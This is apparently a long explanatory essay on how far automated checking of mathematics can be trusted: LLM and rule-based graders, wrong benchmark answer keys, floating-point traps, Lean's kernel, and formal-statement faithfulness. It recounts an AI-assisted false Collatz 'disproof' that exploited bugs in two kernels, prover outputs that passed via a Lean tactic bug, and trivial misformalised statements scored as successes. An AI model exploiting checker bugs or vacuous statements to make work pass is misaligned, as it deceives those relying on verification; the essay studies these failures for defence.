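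On 500 answers to problems from MATH500, a standard set of competition questions, the rule-based grader rejected 52 correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. The language model rejected 81 correct answers and accepted 168 wrong ones. The paper does not give the total number of correct answers, but the language model's errors imply that it was between 81 and 332 (500 minus 168). Assuming that both graders marked the same answers, the rule-based grader rejected at least about 16% of the correct ones (52 of 332).

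For the language model, the likelihood ratio of a pass, with $c$ correct answers, is

$$\frac{1-81/c}{168/(500-c)}$$

and no value of $c$ makes this larger than 1.06. A pass from this judge barely changed the odds that an answer was correct. The rule-based grader let through none of at least 168 wrong answers, so its false-acceptance rate was probably below 2%, and its likelihood ratio probably above 40. The paper's setup names TinyV, a small model with 1.5 billion parameters, as its language-model verifier, and larger judges can do much better.

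Many training systems combine rule-based and language-model graders by running the rule-based grader first and sending only its rejections to the language model. TinyV, one such model, overturned 23% of the rejections it received in one training run and 27% in another. This arrangement can only add acceptances. It recovers correct answers in an unusual format, but the language model is the less reliable grader and can also accept wrong answers that the rule-based grader rejected.

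The same paper cites an earlier analysis in which more than 38% of the answers a rule-based grader rejected were correct. The false-rejection rate, which is the share of correct answers that are rejected, can be far lower when most answers are correct. For example, a grader that rejects 6 of 90 correct answers and all 10 wrong ones has a false-rejection rate of 6.7%, although 37.5% of its rejections are mistakes.

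### Errors that need no human judge

Counting a grader's errors normally requires knowing which answers are correct. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) avoids this by rewriting the key to produce test answers. If the key is the fraction 1/2, then 1/2 followed by a full stop is the same answer, and a grader that rejects it has made a false rejection. Adding 1 to a numerical key produces a different answer, and a grader that accepts it has made a false acceptance. The method works even when the key is false, because it tests only how the grader compares answers with the key.

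Xin, an independent researcher, wrote 43 rewriting rules in 14 categories and applied them to 4,990 answers. About 3,000 came from existing benchmarks, and Xin generated the rest because those benchmarks contain few sets and intervals. Xin tested four graders, which produced 307,420 verdicts. Two were configurations of Hugging Face's math-verify library. The default reads the typesetting language LaTeX, and the other reads only plain expressions. The third grader was a string normaliser from the DeepSeek-Math project, and the fourth tried string, numerical and symbolic comparison in turn. Xin scored each grader only on the categories it is meant to handle.

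The string normaliser accepted 95.2% of the equivalent answers, the three-stage grader 87.3%, default math-verify 79.9% and its plain-expression configuration 53.8%. The two math-verify configurations disagreed on half of the pairs. A benchmark score therefore depends on the grader's settings, which papers seldom report. Whenever the three-stage grader failed to accept an equivalent answer, it had returned no verdict, for example because it could not parse a set. A training system that treats "no verdict" as "wrong" turns these cases into false rejections.

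Rejection rates differed greatly by category:

| Change to a correct answer | math-verify, default | math-verify, plain expressions | String normaliser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whitespace and punctuation | 37.2% | 50.0% | 4.4% |
| Notation for sets | 37.5% | – | – |
| Bracket commands | 18.7% | – | not given |
| Fraction and decimal forms | not given | 19.1% | 25.4% |
| Square roots | 0.2% | – | 35.1% |
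| Unreduced fractions | 0.0% | – | – |

(A dash marks a category that the grader is not meant to handle.)

Xin emphasises that whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of default math-verify's failures, and concludes that better text cleaning would fix most of them. But half of the rewritten answers in the test were whitespace or punctuation changes, and the default configuration had just as high a failure rate on sets. As Xin notes, real models do not produce these variants in the same proportions, so none of these percentages can be used to predict how many answers a grader would mark wrongly in use.

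The most serious false acceptances came from the three-stage grader's tolerance, which treated two numbers as equal if they differed by no more than one part in 10,000. The grader rejected every answer that was off by one when the key was below 10,000, but accepted every such answer when the key was 10,000 or more, including 10,001 for 10,000. It accepted 16% of off-by-one answers on average across all sizes, a figure that hides this split. A relative tolerance makes sense for measurements and rounded decimals, but a grader should compare whole numbers exactly in counting problems, where an answer that is off by one is wrong.

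### When the key is wrong

If an answer key is wrong, even a grader that compares answers with it perfectly will reject the true answer and accept the false one. FrontierMath, a set of several hundred very hard problems that mathematicians wrote for the research organisation Epoch AI, had many wrong answers in its key.

FrontierMath was well protected against matching errors. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) prints the prompt, which asks the model for a Python function that returns the answer as an object of a stated type, often an integer. This format removes the need to extract an answer from prose, but it also limits which problems the benchmark can include. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that every answer has to be a number or another easily described object, and argues that contests with this restriction require rather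 different skills from contests without it.

The keys were harder to protect from errors. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours to solve, and the hardest take days, so checking one properly takes nearly as much work as solving it. The LessWrong post also reported that the first public example problem contained a formula that made no sense. The problem's author confirmed the mistake, which apparently nobody had pointed out before. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* recorded faults in two problems in Tier 4, the most difficult group. One was in the grading program, so Epoch could re-grade models' existing answers.

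Early human reviews had suggested that about one problem in 20 needed correcting, according to Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a consultancy's blog post. Epoch then used AI systems to review the whole set. By May 2026, the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, and people began to check the flags. Epoch released the corrected version on 12 June, with 135 problems changed and 12 removed, or 42% of the original 350.

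Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical" and reports that all scores rose while the ranking of models stayed similar. If every error had made the answer key wrong, a perfect solver would have scored only 62% on the old Tier 4.

Digital Applied reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about 35.4% on Tier 4 before the corrections and 72.5% after, and attributes most of the rise to them. The percentages fit 17 correct answers out of 48 private problems before and 29 out of 40 after. Removing seven problems that the model had failed would raise 17 out of 48 to 17 out of 41, or 41%. The other 12 correct answers equal the number of Tier 4 problems that Epoch corrected, so the corrections could account for the whole rise only if GPT-5.5 solved every corrected problem. It had solved only about 17 of the 30 or so unchanged problems, so differences between the two runs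 probably explain part of the rise.

Reviewing a key with AI systems can introduce a bias. Models find an error most easily where their answer differs from the key. If they make the same mistake as the person who wrote the problem, there is no disagreement to investigate, and the wrong answer stays in the key. The corrections will therefore tend to raise scores, even if the original key had as many errors in the models' favour as against them. Human review of the flagged problems does not remove this bias, because the unflagged problems are never reviewed.

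As models improve, errors in the answer key make up a larger share of their apparent mistakes. Suppose 5% of the answers in the key are wrong and a model answers 95% of the questions correctly, with the two kinds of error independent. About 4.75% of the model's answers are then correct but marked wrong, and about as many are incorrect and marked wrong, so about half of its apparent mistakes are errors in the key. For a model that is right only half the time, the share is about 5%.

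Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, had a further source of wrong keys because its organisers accepted a question only if leading models failed to give the stored answer. Suppose 5% of the submitted keys are wrong, and the models correctly answer 80% of the questions with correct keys. Out of 100 submissions, this filter keeps all 5 with wrong keys and 19 of the other 95, so 21% of the remaining questions have a wrong key.

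In July 2025 the research non-profit FutureHouse published an audit of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. An AI agent compared the answers and their explanations with the scientific literature, and experts reviewed a sample. FutureHouse estimated that published evidence directly contradicted 29% of the answers, give or take 3.7 points. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the answer in the key was oganesson. Physicists have made only a few atoms of this synthetic element, each lasting about a thousandth of a second, and chemists expect it to be a solid at room temperature.

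The exam's creators replied with their own review, in which experts disagreed with the key on about 18% of a sample of biology, chemistry and health questions. They estimated 15.4% for the whole public set and announced a version of the exam that they would keep revising. FutureHouse had counted conflicts with published papers, which may themselves be wrong, while the creators counted disagreements that remained after experts discussed them. Neither method measures exactly the share of wrong answers in the key, but even the lowest estimate would account for many of the errors of a model that scores above 80%.

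### Testing a claim about infinitely many cases

Some claims need no key because a grader can compute the answer directly. For example, a grader can check whether three points have the same image under Alpöge's map by evaluating the map at each one. The other half of his counterexample is the claim that the map's Jacobian determinant is −2 at every point. A grader can't check this by evaluating the determinant at each point, because there are infinitely many.

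A finite number of tests can still prove that the determinant is −2 everywhere. The determinant is a polynomial, and the formulas for the map show that its degree is at most 8 in $x$, 7 in $y$ and 2 in $z$. If such a polynomial equals −2 at every point of a grid with 9 values of $x$, 8 of $y$ and 3 of $z$, it equals −2 everywhere, so exact evaluation at those 216 points is enough for a proof.

To save time, a grader could instead test one random point whose coordinates are whole numbers from 1 to 1,400,000. The terms have total degree at most 14, so by the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, a polynomial that is not −2 everywhere equals −2 at no more than 14 in 1,400,000 of these points. The false-acceptance rate is therefore at most 1 in 100,000, and testing a second independent point lowers that bound to 1 in 10 billion. Few other checks have a provable false-acceptance rate.

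Claims about all whole numbers usually have no such bound. In 1919 George Pólya considered how many prime factors a number has, counting repeated ones, so that 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three. He conjectured that for every $n$ from 2 onwards, at least half of the numbers from 1 to $n$ have an odd number of prime factors. Up to 10 there is a tie, with 2, 3, 5, 7 and 8 on the odd side and 1, 4, 6, 9 and 10 on the even side. (The number 1 has no prime factors, and zero is even.) In symbols, with Ω(k) for the number of prime factors of $k$, the conjecture is that

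$$L(n)=\sum_{k=1}^{n}(-1)^{\Omega(k)}\le 0 \quad\text{for all } n\ge 2.$$

Pólya had checked his conjecture up to about 1,500. In 1958 Brian Haselgrove proved it false without finding a specific counterexample, and he estimated that one would lie near a number with 362 digits. Two years later R. Sherman Lehman found one at 906,180,359. In 1980 Minoru Tanaka showed that the smallest is 906,150,257. Up to that point, numbers with an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, outnumber those with an odd number by one. A grader who had tested every case up to 900 million would have found no exception and accepted a false claim.

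Tests of this kind give stronger evidence when theory suggests where exceptions would be. The number of ways to write an even number as a sum of two primes tends to grow with the number (28 has two and 100 has six), so if small even numbers all satisfy Goldbach's conjecture, a large exception would be surprising. For Pólya's conjecture, theory instead gave reason for doubt. In 1942 Albert Ingham showed that it would imply not only the Riemann hypothesis but also exact numerical relations between the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which mathematicians had no reason to expect. A long run of successes was therefore weaker evidence for Pólya's conjecture than a run of the same length is for Goldbach's.

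A finite test can also complete a proof when a theorem covers every case beyond some point. The weak Goldbach conjecture states that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. Harald Helfgott's 2013 proof, which mathematicians widely accept, covers the numbers above 10²⁷. He and David Platt used a computer to verify the conjecture up to almost 10³¹, which covers the rest. They built a list of primes with gaps of less than 4 × 10¹⁸, so they did not have to test each number. Subtracting a suitable prime on the list from any odd number in the range leaves an even number that Oliveira e Silva's computation had already shown to be the sum of two primes.

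### Rounded numbers and rigorous bounds

All of these tests use whole numbers, which a computer can handle exactly. Many claims involve real numbers such as π, and computers usually store those in floating-point form, rounded to about 16 significant digits. Agreement between two rounded values is then evidence of equality, but it does not prove it. An integral that David and Jonathan Borwein published in 2001 shows how misleading it can be:

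$$\int_0^\infty \frac{\sin x}{x}\cdot\frac{\sin(x/3)}{x/3}\cdots\frac{\sin(x/13)}{x/13}\,dx=\frac{\pi}{2}$$

The integral from 0 to ∞ of the product of sin(x)/x, sin(x/3)/(x/3), sin(x/5)/(x/5) and so on is exactly π/2 with one to seven factors. Adding the eighth factor, for $x/15$, makes it about 2.3 × 10⁻¹¹ smaller. The two values are identical to ten decimal places, so a numerical grader working to that precision would accept the false claim that the integral with eight factors is also π/2. Only the theory explains the change. The integral stays at π/2 as long as 1/3 + 1/5 + 1/7 + … is at most 1, and adding 1/15 raises this sum from 0.955 to 1.022.

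More digits expose that error, and repeating a calculation at higher precision is a common safeguard. It can fail when a calculation subtracts nearly equal large numbers. In 1988 Siegfried Rump gave the example

$$333.75b^6+a^2(11a^2b^2-b^6-121b^4-2)+5.5b^8+\frac{a}{2b}$$

with $a=77617$ and $b=33096$. An IBM mainframe computed it at three levels of precision and each time got about 1.1726. The true value is about −0.8274, so even the sign was wrong. The large terms cancel to leave −2, and at all three precisions rounding lost that −2 completely. The three runs agreed because they shared the same weakness.

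Interval arithmetic shows how much rounding could have affected a result. The computer stores a lower and an upper bound for each quantity and rounds the lower one down and the upper one up, so the true value must lie between them. With three decimals, 1/3 becomes the interval from 0.333 to 0.334, and three times that becomes 0.999 to 1.002. For Rump's expression at ordinary precision, the method gives an enormous interval that extends to both sides of zero, so the grader can see that the calculation does not determine even the sign of the answer.

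An interval can also stand for infinitely many inputs at once. One example is the claim that $x^2-x+1$ is positive for every $x$ between 0 and 1. Using the whole range as a single input gives an interval from 0 to 2, which does not prove the claim because it includes 0. Splitting the range in half gives 0.5 to 1.25 for the lower half and 0.25 to 1.5 for the upper. Both intervals are above zero, so these two calculations prove the claim for every $x$ in the range. Testing a million values of $x$ in ordinary floating-point arithmetic would leave the values between them unchecked.

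The method can prove that one quantity is larger than another, but it cannot prove that two real numbers are equal without further argument, because the interval for their difference nearly always has some width. The bounds can also be too wide to be useful, as they were in the single calculation for $x^2-x+1$, and splitting the range into enough pieces to narrow them may take too long.

Even a successful calculation is only as reliable as the program that ran it. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, the claim that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges. He used interval arithmetic to establish many inequalities. After several years the referees reported that they were 99% certain of the proof but could not check all the computer calculations. Hales then led a project, completed in 2014, to rewrite the whole argument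 for proof assistants.

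## What a machine-checked proof certifies

Hales's team needed a computer to check the proof's reasoning as well as its calculations. Proof assistants do this, and Alpöge used one called Lean for the Riemann hypothesis. If Lean accepts a proof and its kernel has no bug, the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms. Lean does not check whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended.

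### From code to proof term

In most programming languages, every value has a type, such as whole number or text. In Lean a mathematical statement is also a type, and the values of that type are its proofs. To check a proof, Lean checks that an expression has the right type. Here is a complete theorem with its proof:

```lean
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := by
  constructor
  · exact h.right
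  · exact h.left
```

The first line is the formal statement: for any statements p and q, if "p and q" holds, then so does "q and p". The letter h is a name for the assumption. The other lines are instructions called tactics. `constructor` splits the goal into its two halves, and each `exact` supplies a proof of one half. A large program called the elaborator runs the tactics and produces a proof term:

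```lean
fun p q h => And.intro h.right h.left
```

The kernel receives the term and the statement. Since h has type p ∧ q, h.right has type q and h.left has type p. `And.intro` combines proofs of two statements into a proof of both, so the term proves q ∧ p, as the theorem requires. If h.left and h.right were swapped, the term would prove p ∧ q, and the kernel would reject it.

The kernel also has to compute. A proof of 2 + 2 = 4 can be the single word `rfl`, short for reflexivity, and the kernel checks that proof by evaluating both sides of the equation.

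The kernel checks a term the same way whether a mathematician, a tactic or a language model produced it. In a forum thread (Carneiro and Wieser, 2024), Mario Carneiro explained that the elaborator has its own type checker, but that it is much bigger than the kernel and more likely to have bugs. Because the kernel checks the result again, nobody has to trust the elaborator.

### Axioms, placeholders and compiled code

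Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, uses three standard axioms. The first makes two statements equal if each implies the other. The second, the axiom of choice, picks an element from any type that has one. The third guarantees that when a construction merges related objects, as a clock merges 1 and 13, the merged objects are equal. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems. The list for `swap` is empty.

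An author who has not yet proved a step can write `sorry` in its place. Lean then accepts the theorem provisionally, shows a warning, and includes a special axiom in the list of axioms the proof depends on. An author can also declare any statement P to be an axiom and then "prove" P by citing it. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026), an audit of five sets of Lean problems, recommends that graders forbid added axioms and always inspect the list.

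Lean's messages do not always reveal an incomplete proof. Before version 4.20.0, a bug in the tactic `apply?`, which searches the library for a theorem that fits, could make Lean report success on a proof that the kernel had never accepted. The tactic inserted a `sorry` without triggering the usual warning. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, at least three proofs that DeepSeek claimed for its model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug.

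Some proofs need a computation that would take the kernel too long. Lean's `native_decide` tactic compiles the computation into machine code, runs it, and adds an axiom asserting that the result is correct. A grader who accepts this axiom has to trust Lean's entire compiler as well as the kernel. Compiler bugs have led to proofs of `False`, a statement that should be unprovable and that implies every other statement.

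Errors can also arise in the software between the kernel and the screen. In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits published *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, which includes a screenshot of Lean 4.33.1 showing check marks beside a nonsensical proof. The fault was in a low-level function that cuts pieces out of text, but the kernel's rules were sound.

A Lean file can contain metaprograms, which run while Lean processes the file and can interfere with the kernel if they run in the same process. A grader who does not trust the author should therefore export the proof to a file that contains only definitions, statements and proof terms, then check that file separately. The Lean community's tool `comparator`, which is meant for such cases, compares the theorem with a trusted copy of the statement, allows only a conservative set of axioms, and rules out `native_decide`.

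The computer can also fail, but a random fault is unlikely to make the checker accept a proof it should reject, and even less likely to do so again on another machine.

### Consistency relative to set theory

Even a perfect kernel would be useless if Lean's logic were inconsistent, because every statement would then have a proof. Lean cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, so logicians compare its logic with set theory. In 2019 Carneiro showed that Lean's logic, as it then stood, is consistent if and only if an extension of ZFC is. The extension adds, for each whole number n, the axiom that at least n inaccessible cardinals exist. An inaccessible cardinal is an infinite size so large that the sets below it satisfy all the axioms of ZFC. Lean needs this strength because it has an infinite sequence of universes, which are types whose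 members are types. Most set theorists believe the extension is consistent, but it assumes more than ordinary mathematics needs.

A consistent system can still prove false statements. For example, if ZFC is consistent, it stays consistent when the false axiom "ZFC is inconsistent" is added. Carneiro's proof guarantees more than consistency because it interprets Lean's types as sets. If the required cardinals exist, what Lean proves about whole numbers is true.

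If Lean is consistent, then a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis guarantees that the hypothesis is true. The hypothesis is the claim that every zero of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood ones, lies on a particular line. If it were false, a computation could confirm a zero off the line, just as one could confirm a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture. Lean could then prove both the hypothesis and its negation, so it would be inconsistent.

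The 2019 result does not carry over directly to the current version, Lean 4, because Lean 4 has features that the older logic lacked, according to *Lean4Lean* (2024), which presents a Lean kernel written in Lean. One is nested inductive types, which are recursive definitions that pass through another type, such as a tree defined as a list of smaller trees. In January 2026, the abstract of a talk at the programming-languages conference POPL, *Lean4Lean Mechanizing the Metatheory of Lean*, described the theory behind Lean as not yet completely understood. Nobody had yet formalised the proof that Lean's logic is sound.

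By November, two checkers, con-leche and con-ron, had formal proofs that, relative to set theory, they cannot accept a false proof. Such a proof gives much stronger assurance than a record of passing tests. Users still have to trust the compiler and the hardware, because a theorem about a program's code does not cover how a machine runs it.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" produced with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`, and Lean's official kernel accepted it, as did a week-old version of nanoda, the main independent kernel, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

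Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean and leads the non-profit that develops it, the Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO), explained what had happened in an August postmortem. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian's post on the forum Tildes, quotes it at length. When processing certain nested inductive types, the official kernel dropped part of the definition before checking it. Ordinary Lean code could not trigger the bug, because the elaborator checks that part first, but a metaprogram could send a definition straight to the kernel. Nanoda did check the part that the official kernel skipped, but its older version had an unrelated bug, a missing check on a type's name in one kind of expression. Kumar's proof used the part that the official kernel skipped to hold an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted.

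On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False` and reported it. The developers pushed a fix within an hour, and Lean 4.32.2 came out the same day. Nanoda's developers had fixed their own bug a week before the report, so an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected the disproof. `comparator` would not have caught it by itself, according to the release note in Lean FRO's *The Lean Language Reference* (2026).

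Kumar thought the timing of the two bugs was a coincidence, but could not rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggested instead that both surfaced at about the same time because models had become good enough to find them. Other fixes give his explanation some support. Six days earlier, Lean 4.32.1 had repaired another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lean FRO's *The Lean Language Reference* lists further soundness fixes for August.

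De Moura classed the Collatz bug as an error in the code, not a flaw in Lean's logic. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a blog post about the case, blames the kernel's design for putting too much in the kernel. A kernel that handles nested inductive types itself has more code that could contain bugs than one that leaves them to untrusted code and checks only a simpler translation. The post also acknowledges that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants, so a different design would reduce the risk but not remove it.

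### Can independent kernels fail together?

The usual argument for running several kernels is that a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* repeated this argument in November. The argument is good when errors are accidental, because independent errors rarely coincide.

It does not apply to a person or an AI system that searches for a false proof that both kernels accept. Once found, such a proof will pass both kernels every time. The two bugs need not be the same, as long as one proof can exploit both. The official kernel's bug made that easy because the kernel did not inspect one part of the definition, and that part could hold whatever another kernel would wrongly accept.

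The Collatz case therefore weakens the argument from rarity, but independent kernels remain useful. De Moura concluded that checking with an independent kernel still works, since the false disproof needed two distinct bugs, but that users must keep both kernels up to date. An attacker has to find unfixed bugs in all the kernels at the same time and exploit them in a single proof. Each extra kernel makes this harder, although nobody can say by how much.

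An extra kernel helps less if it shares code with another. Lean4lean derives from the official kernel and is "not really an independent implementation", according to *Checker "lean4lean"* on the Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that tests kernels. It also had the July bug. *Checker "nanobruijn"* describes nanobruijn as a fork of nanoda. By contrast, kiota was written from scratch, according to *Checker "kiota"*, and it checks all of Mathlib in about 37 minutes.

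Programmers who work separately can still make the same mistake. VulnCheck's security advisory *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* reports that the official kernel also failed to check that the type named in a certain kind of expression was correct. That sounds like nanoda's bug. If it is, both kernels lacked the same check. De Moura was still right that the false disproof relied on a different bug in each, which is possible because a missing check is not always exploitable by itself.

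The same caution applies to counting checkers. Anthropic lists `comparator` and nanoda as two independent external checkers for its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which is about 13 million lines of Lean. Only nanoda adds protection against a bug in the official kernel that survives export, because `comparator` is vulnerable to the same bug unless the user adds another kernel.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

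Four months after the Collatz case, Alpöge released a proof that no one could read in full. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he published a four-page statement and the Lean files, but not the machine-generated draft of more than 250,000 pages. He admitted that he was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and said the Lean code should settle any doubt. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* gives the size of the Lean code as 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files.

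An AI system helped to find a proof that nobody had read, and the proof could have relied on a kernel bug by accident. The Lean and Mathlib communities judged the proof by four criteria published on the Xena Project blog on 12 November, eight days before the announcement. The formal statement had to be correct, the library had to compile, the code had to prove that statement, and the proof had to be valid.

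The formal statement was a definition from Mathlib, not one Alpöge wrote. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it, though the joint statement does not name them. The definition requires every zero of the zeta function to have real part 1/2, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. It also excludes the point 1, where the function has no ordinary value. Volunteers put this statement in a separate file that imported only Mathlib, then used `comparator` and con-leche to confirm that Alpöge's theorem stated exactly the same thing. This prevents an author from quietly changing a definition to make the theorem easier to prove.

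Dozens of people compiled the library and obtained the same export file, so a faulty machine or an altered copy is unlikely to explain the result. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, kept a public log of the checks. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), he found that the five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

| Checker | Relation to other checkers | Result on the Riemann proof |
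|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | Reference version, in C++ | Accepted, according to the joint statement |
| lean4lean | Port of the official kernel | Accepted all 175,187 modules, five of them after a rerun with a higher step limit |
| nanoda | Independent, in Rust | Accepted in about 27 min 42 s |
| con-leche | Has a formal proof of its soundness | Accepted in about 3 min 15 s |
| con-ron | Has a formal proof of its soundness | Accepted |

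The sources disagree about whether the official kernel had finished checking the exported proof. The joint statement of 21 November lists that kernel among the programs that had checked it. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), a Russian news report, says Sutherland's log showed the kernel's re-check of the full export still running on 22 November. Unwire.hk reports that all the modules had passed through the kernel by then. The most likely explanation is that Sutherland had finished checking the proof module by module but was still running his single check of the whole file, while others had completed theirs.

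The evidence is much stronger than it was for the Collatz disproof. The developers had fixed both bugs that Kumar's proof exploited. The checks ran on an export, so no malicious metaprogram could interfere with them. Most importantly, trust in con-leche and con-ron does not depend on assuming that kernels rarely fail together. They could have accepted a false theorem only if there was an error in their soundness proofs, in the set theory those proofs assume, or in how a computer ran the checkers.

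The Lean and Mathlib communities' "full confidence", which the Lean FRO endorsed, therefore seems justified. Early on, Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem* reported that Maynard was "98 or 99 percent certain" of the result.

The verified result is also broader than the original hypothesis. It covers the generalised version for Dirichlet L-functions, but not for wider classes of functions. Dirichlet L-functions are related to the zeta function, and number theorists use them to study primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15 and so on.

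The Clay Mathematics Institute will not award its prize soon, because its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, then a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has posted a draft that explains the methods to other mathematicians, and Alpöge says he intends to understand the argument and write it up properly.

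## Whether the formal proof matches the informal claim

A reader of a machine-checked proof usually wants to know whether a claim in ordinary mathematical language is true, and often whether the written argument for it is sound. A formal statement is faithful if it expresses the claim's intended meaning, and a formal proof is faithful if it follows the written argument. The proof assistant's kernel checks neither kind of faithfulness, so a model can prove the wrong theorem, or prove the right one by a different argument from the one in its paper.

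### Three versions of the extreme value theorem

The extreme value theorem states that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. (A set of real numbers is compact if it is closed and bounded, like the interval from 0 to 1 with its endpoints.) Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, give three Lean versions, of which only this one is faithful:

```lean
theorem evt_A {K : Set ℝ} (hK : IsCompact K) (hne : K.Nonempty)
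    {f : ℝ → ℝ} (hf : ContinuousOn f K) :
    ∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x
```

The last line means that K has a point x where f is at least as large as at every point y of K.

Another version leaves out `(hne : K.Nonempty)`, the assumption that K has at least one point. It is false, because the empty set is compact and has no point at which f could be largest. The remaining version keeps all the assumptions but swaps the quantifiers in the last line:

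```lean
    ∀ y ∈ K, ∃ x ∈ K, f y ≤ f x
```

Now x can depend on y, so choosing x = y always works. This theorem is true even for discontinuous functions and has nothing to do with maxima.

Lean accepts all three as well-formed statements. The false one is less dangerous to a grader than the trivial one, because no prover will succeed on it and a short Lean proof refutes it. The trivial one has a very short proof, which a benchmark would record as a success.

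The false version is also the most literal translation. The condition that the set is nonempty is missing from the English sentence because mathematicians take it for granted. To translate the sentence faithfully, someone has to know that the author assumed this condition and add it.

### Values that Lean fills in

In ordinary mathematics, 1/0 is undefined. In Lean, a function must return a value for every input of the right type, so Mathlib defines division by zero as zero. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0, and the real square root of −1 is also 0. These conventions cause no contradictions because the theorems about division require a nonzero divisor where necessary.

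Lean's conventions for subtraction and division can change what a formula means. The equation (a − b) + b = a is true for all integers, but for natural numbers in Lean it fails at a = 2 and b = 3, because Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0 and the left side is then 3. On paper, 1/x is never zero, but the Lean statement that 1/x ≠ 0 for every real x is false, because Lean defines 1/0 as 0.

Lean's natural numbers also include zero, so a problem about positive integers needs the condition n > 0. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a problem from CombiBench, a set of 100 combinatorics problems, in which N was the smallest period of a sequence. The formal version assumed that no number below N was a period. But every sequence has period 0, since shifting it by zero places changes nothing. The assumptions therefore contradicted each other, which made the theorem trivial to prove.

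### Who makes the mistake

*Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes an open repository of 7,559 Lean statements, started at Google DeepMind, that includes 1,642 open research problems. It sorts unfaithful statements into three levels:

- At the translation level, the informal statement is accurate and explicit, and the person or system that formalized it made a mistake.
- At the underspecified level, the informal statement is accurate but leaves something out, such as the condition that a set is nonempty.
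- At the source level, the informal statement is not what its author intended.

Contributors have fixed 291 such cases. Two types of translation error, which the paper calls misrepresentation and semantic errors, account for 83% of them.

*Beyond Compilation* (2026), a study of how faithfully models translate statements into Lean, lists 18 benchmark statements that were defective in their original wording. One refers to an interval "as above" that it never defines. Another imposes a condition on the space X when the theorem needs it on the space Y. An exact translation of that second statement is false, but a corrected one no longer matches the text.

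Sometimes formalizing a problem improves its informal statement. Erdős problem 978 originally asked whether infinitely many values of a polynomial of degree k are free of (k − 2)th powers. After several attempts to formalize it, the informal statement gained the conditions that k is greater than 3 and not a power of two, along with a condition on the primes that divide the values.

### An audit of five benchmarks

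In a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited five sets of Lean problems, released in 13 variants with 10,318 problems in total. Their programs look for risky patterns, such as a division whose divisor might be zero, try to prove the missing condition, and report a finding if the proof attempt fails.

The programs made 4,833 findings, including 1,518 about division by zero and 796 about subtraction of natural numbers. Most are only warnings, but 398 have a machine-checked certificate, such as a counterexample or a proof that the hypotheses contradict each other. About half of the certified findings don't seem to be about translation, because 199 findings, all in DeepSeek's ProverBench, concern axioms in the problem files. None of these totals is an error rate, because several variants are copies of the same benchmark and share its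 faults.

Faults in the formal statements can lower or raise scores. The auditors chose 20 problems with certified faults that made them unprovable. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B and Kimina-Prover-8B solved none of these, but solved three and two, respectively, after the auditors corrected the statements. Statements that are weaker than intended raise scores. The provers that the auditors tested did worse on a corrected edition of the ProofNet benchmark than on the original.

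One of the audit's examples shows how hard it is to judge faithfulness. A linear-algebra exercise in ProofNet concerns a linear map T on a finite-dimensional space V. It asks for a proof that V has a subspace U on which T still takes all its values and which contains no nonzero vector that T sends to zero. The Lean version omits "finite-dimensional", which the auditors call essential, but the theorem is true without it. The vectors that T sends to zero form a subspace, and any complement of that subspace works as U. By the axiom of choice, which Mathlib uses, every subspace has a complement, even in infinite dimensions. The Lean statement is therefore more general than the exercise, and proving it also proves the exercise.

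The auditors also tested language models on 92 problems with known labels, asking about six kinds of error in each. GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its warnings were right, and its accuracy was 54.6%. These figures imply that about 15% of the 552 questions involved an error, and that the model falsely flagged about half of the rest. A warning raised the probability of an error only from 15% to 24%. The absence of a warning was more informative, lowering the probability to about 3%. The auditors recommend using such models to choose which statements people should examine.

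### Erdős problem 124

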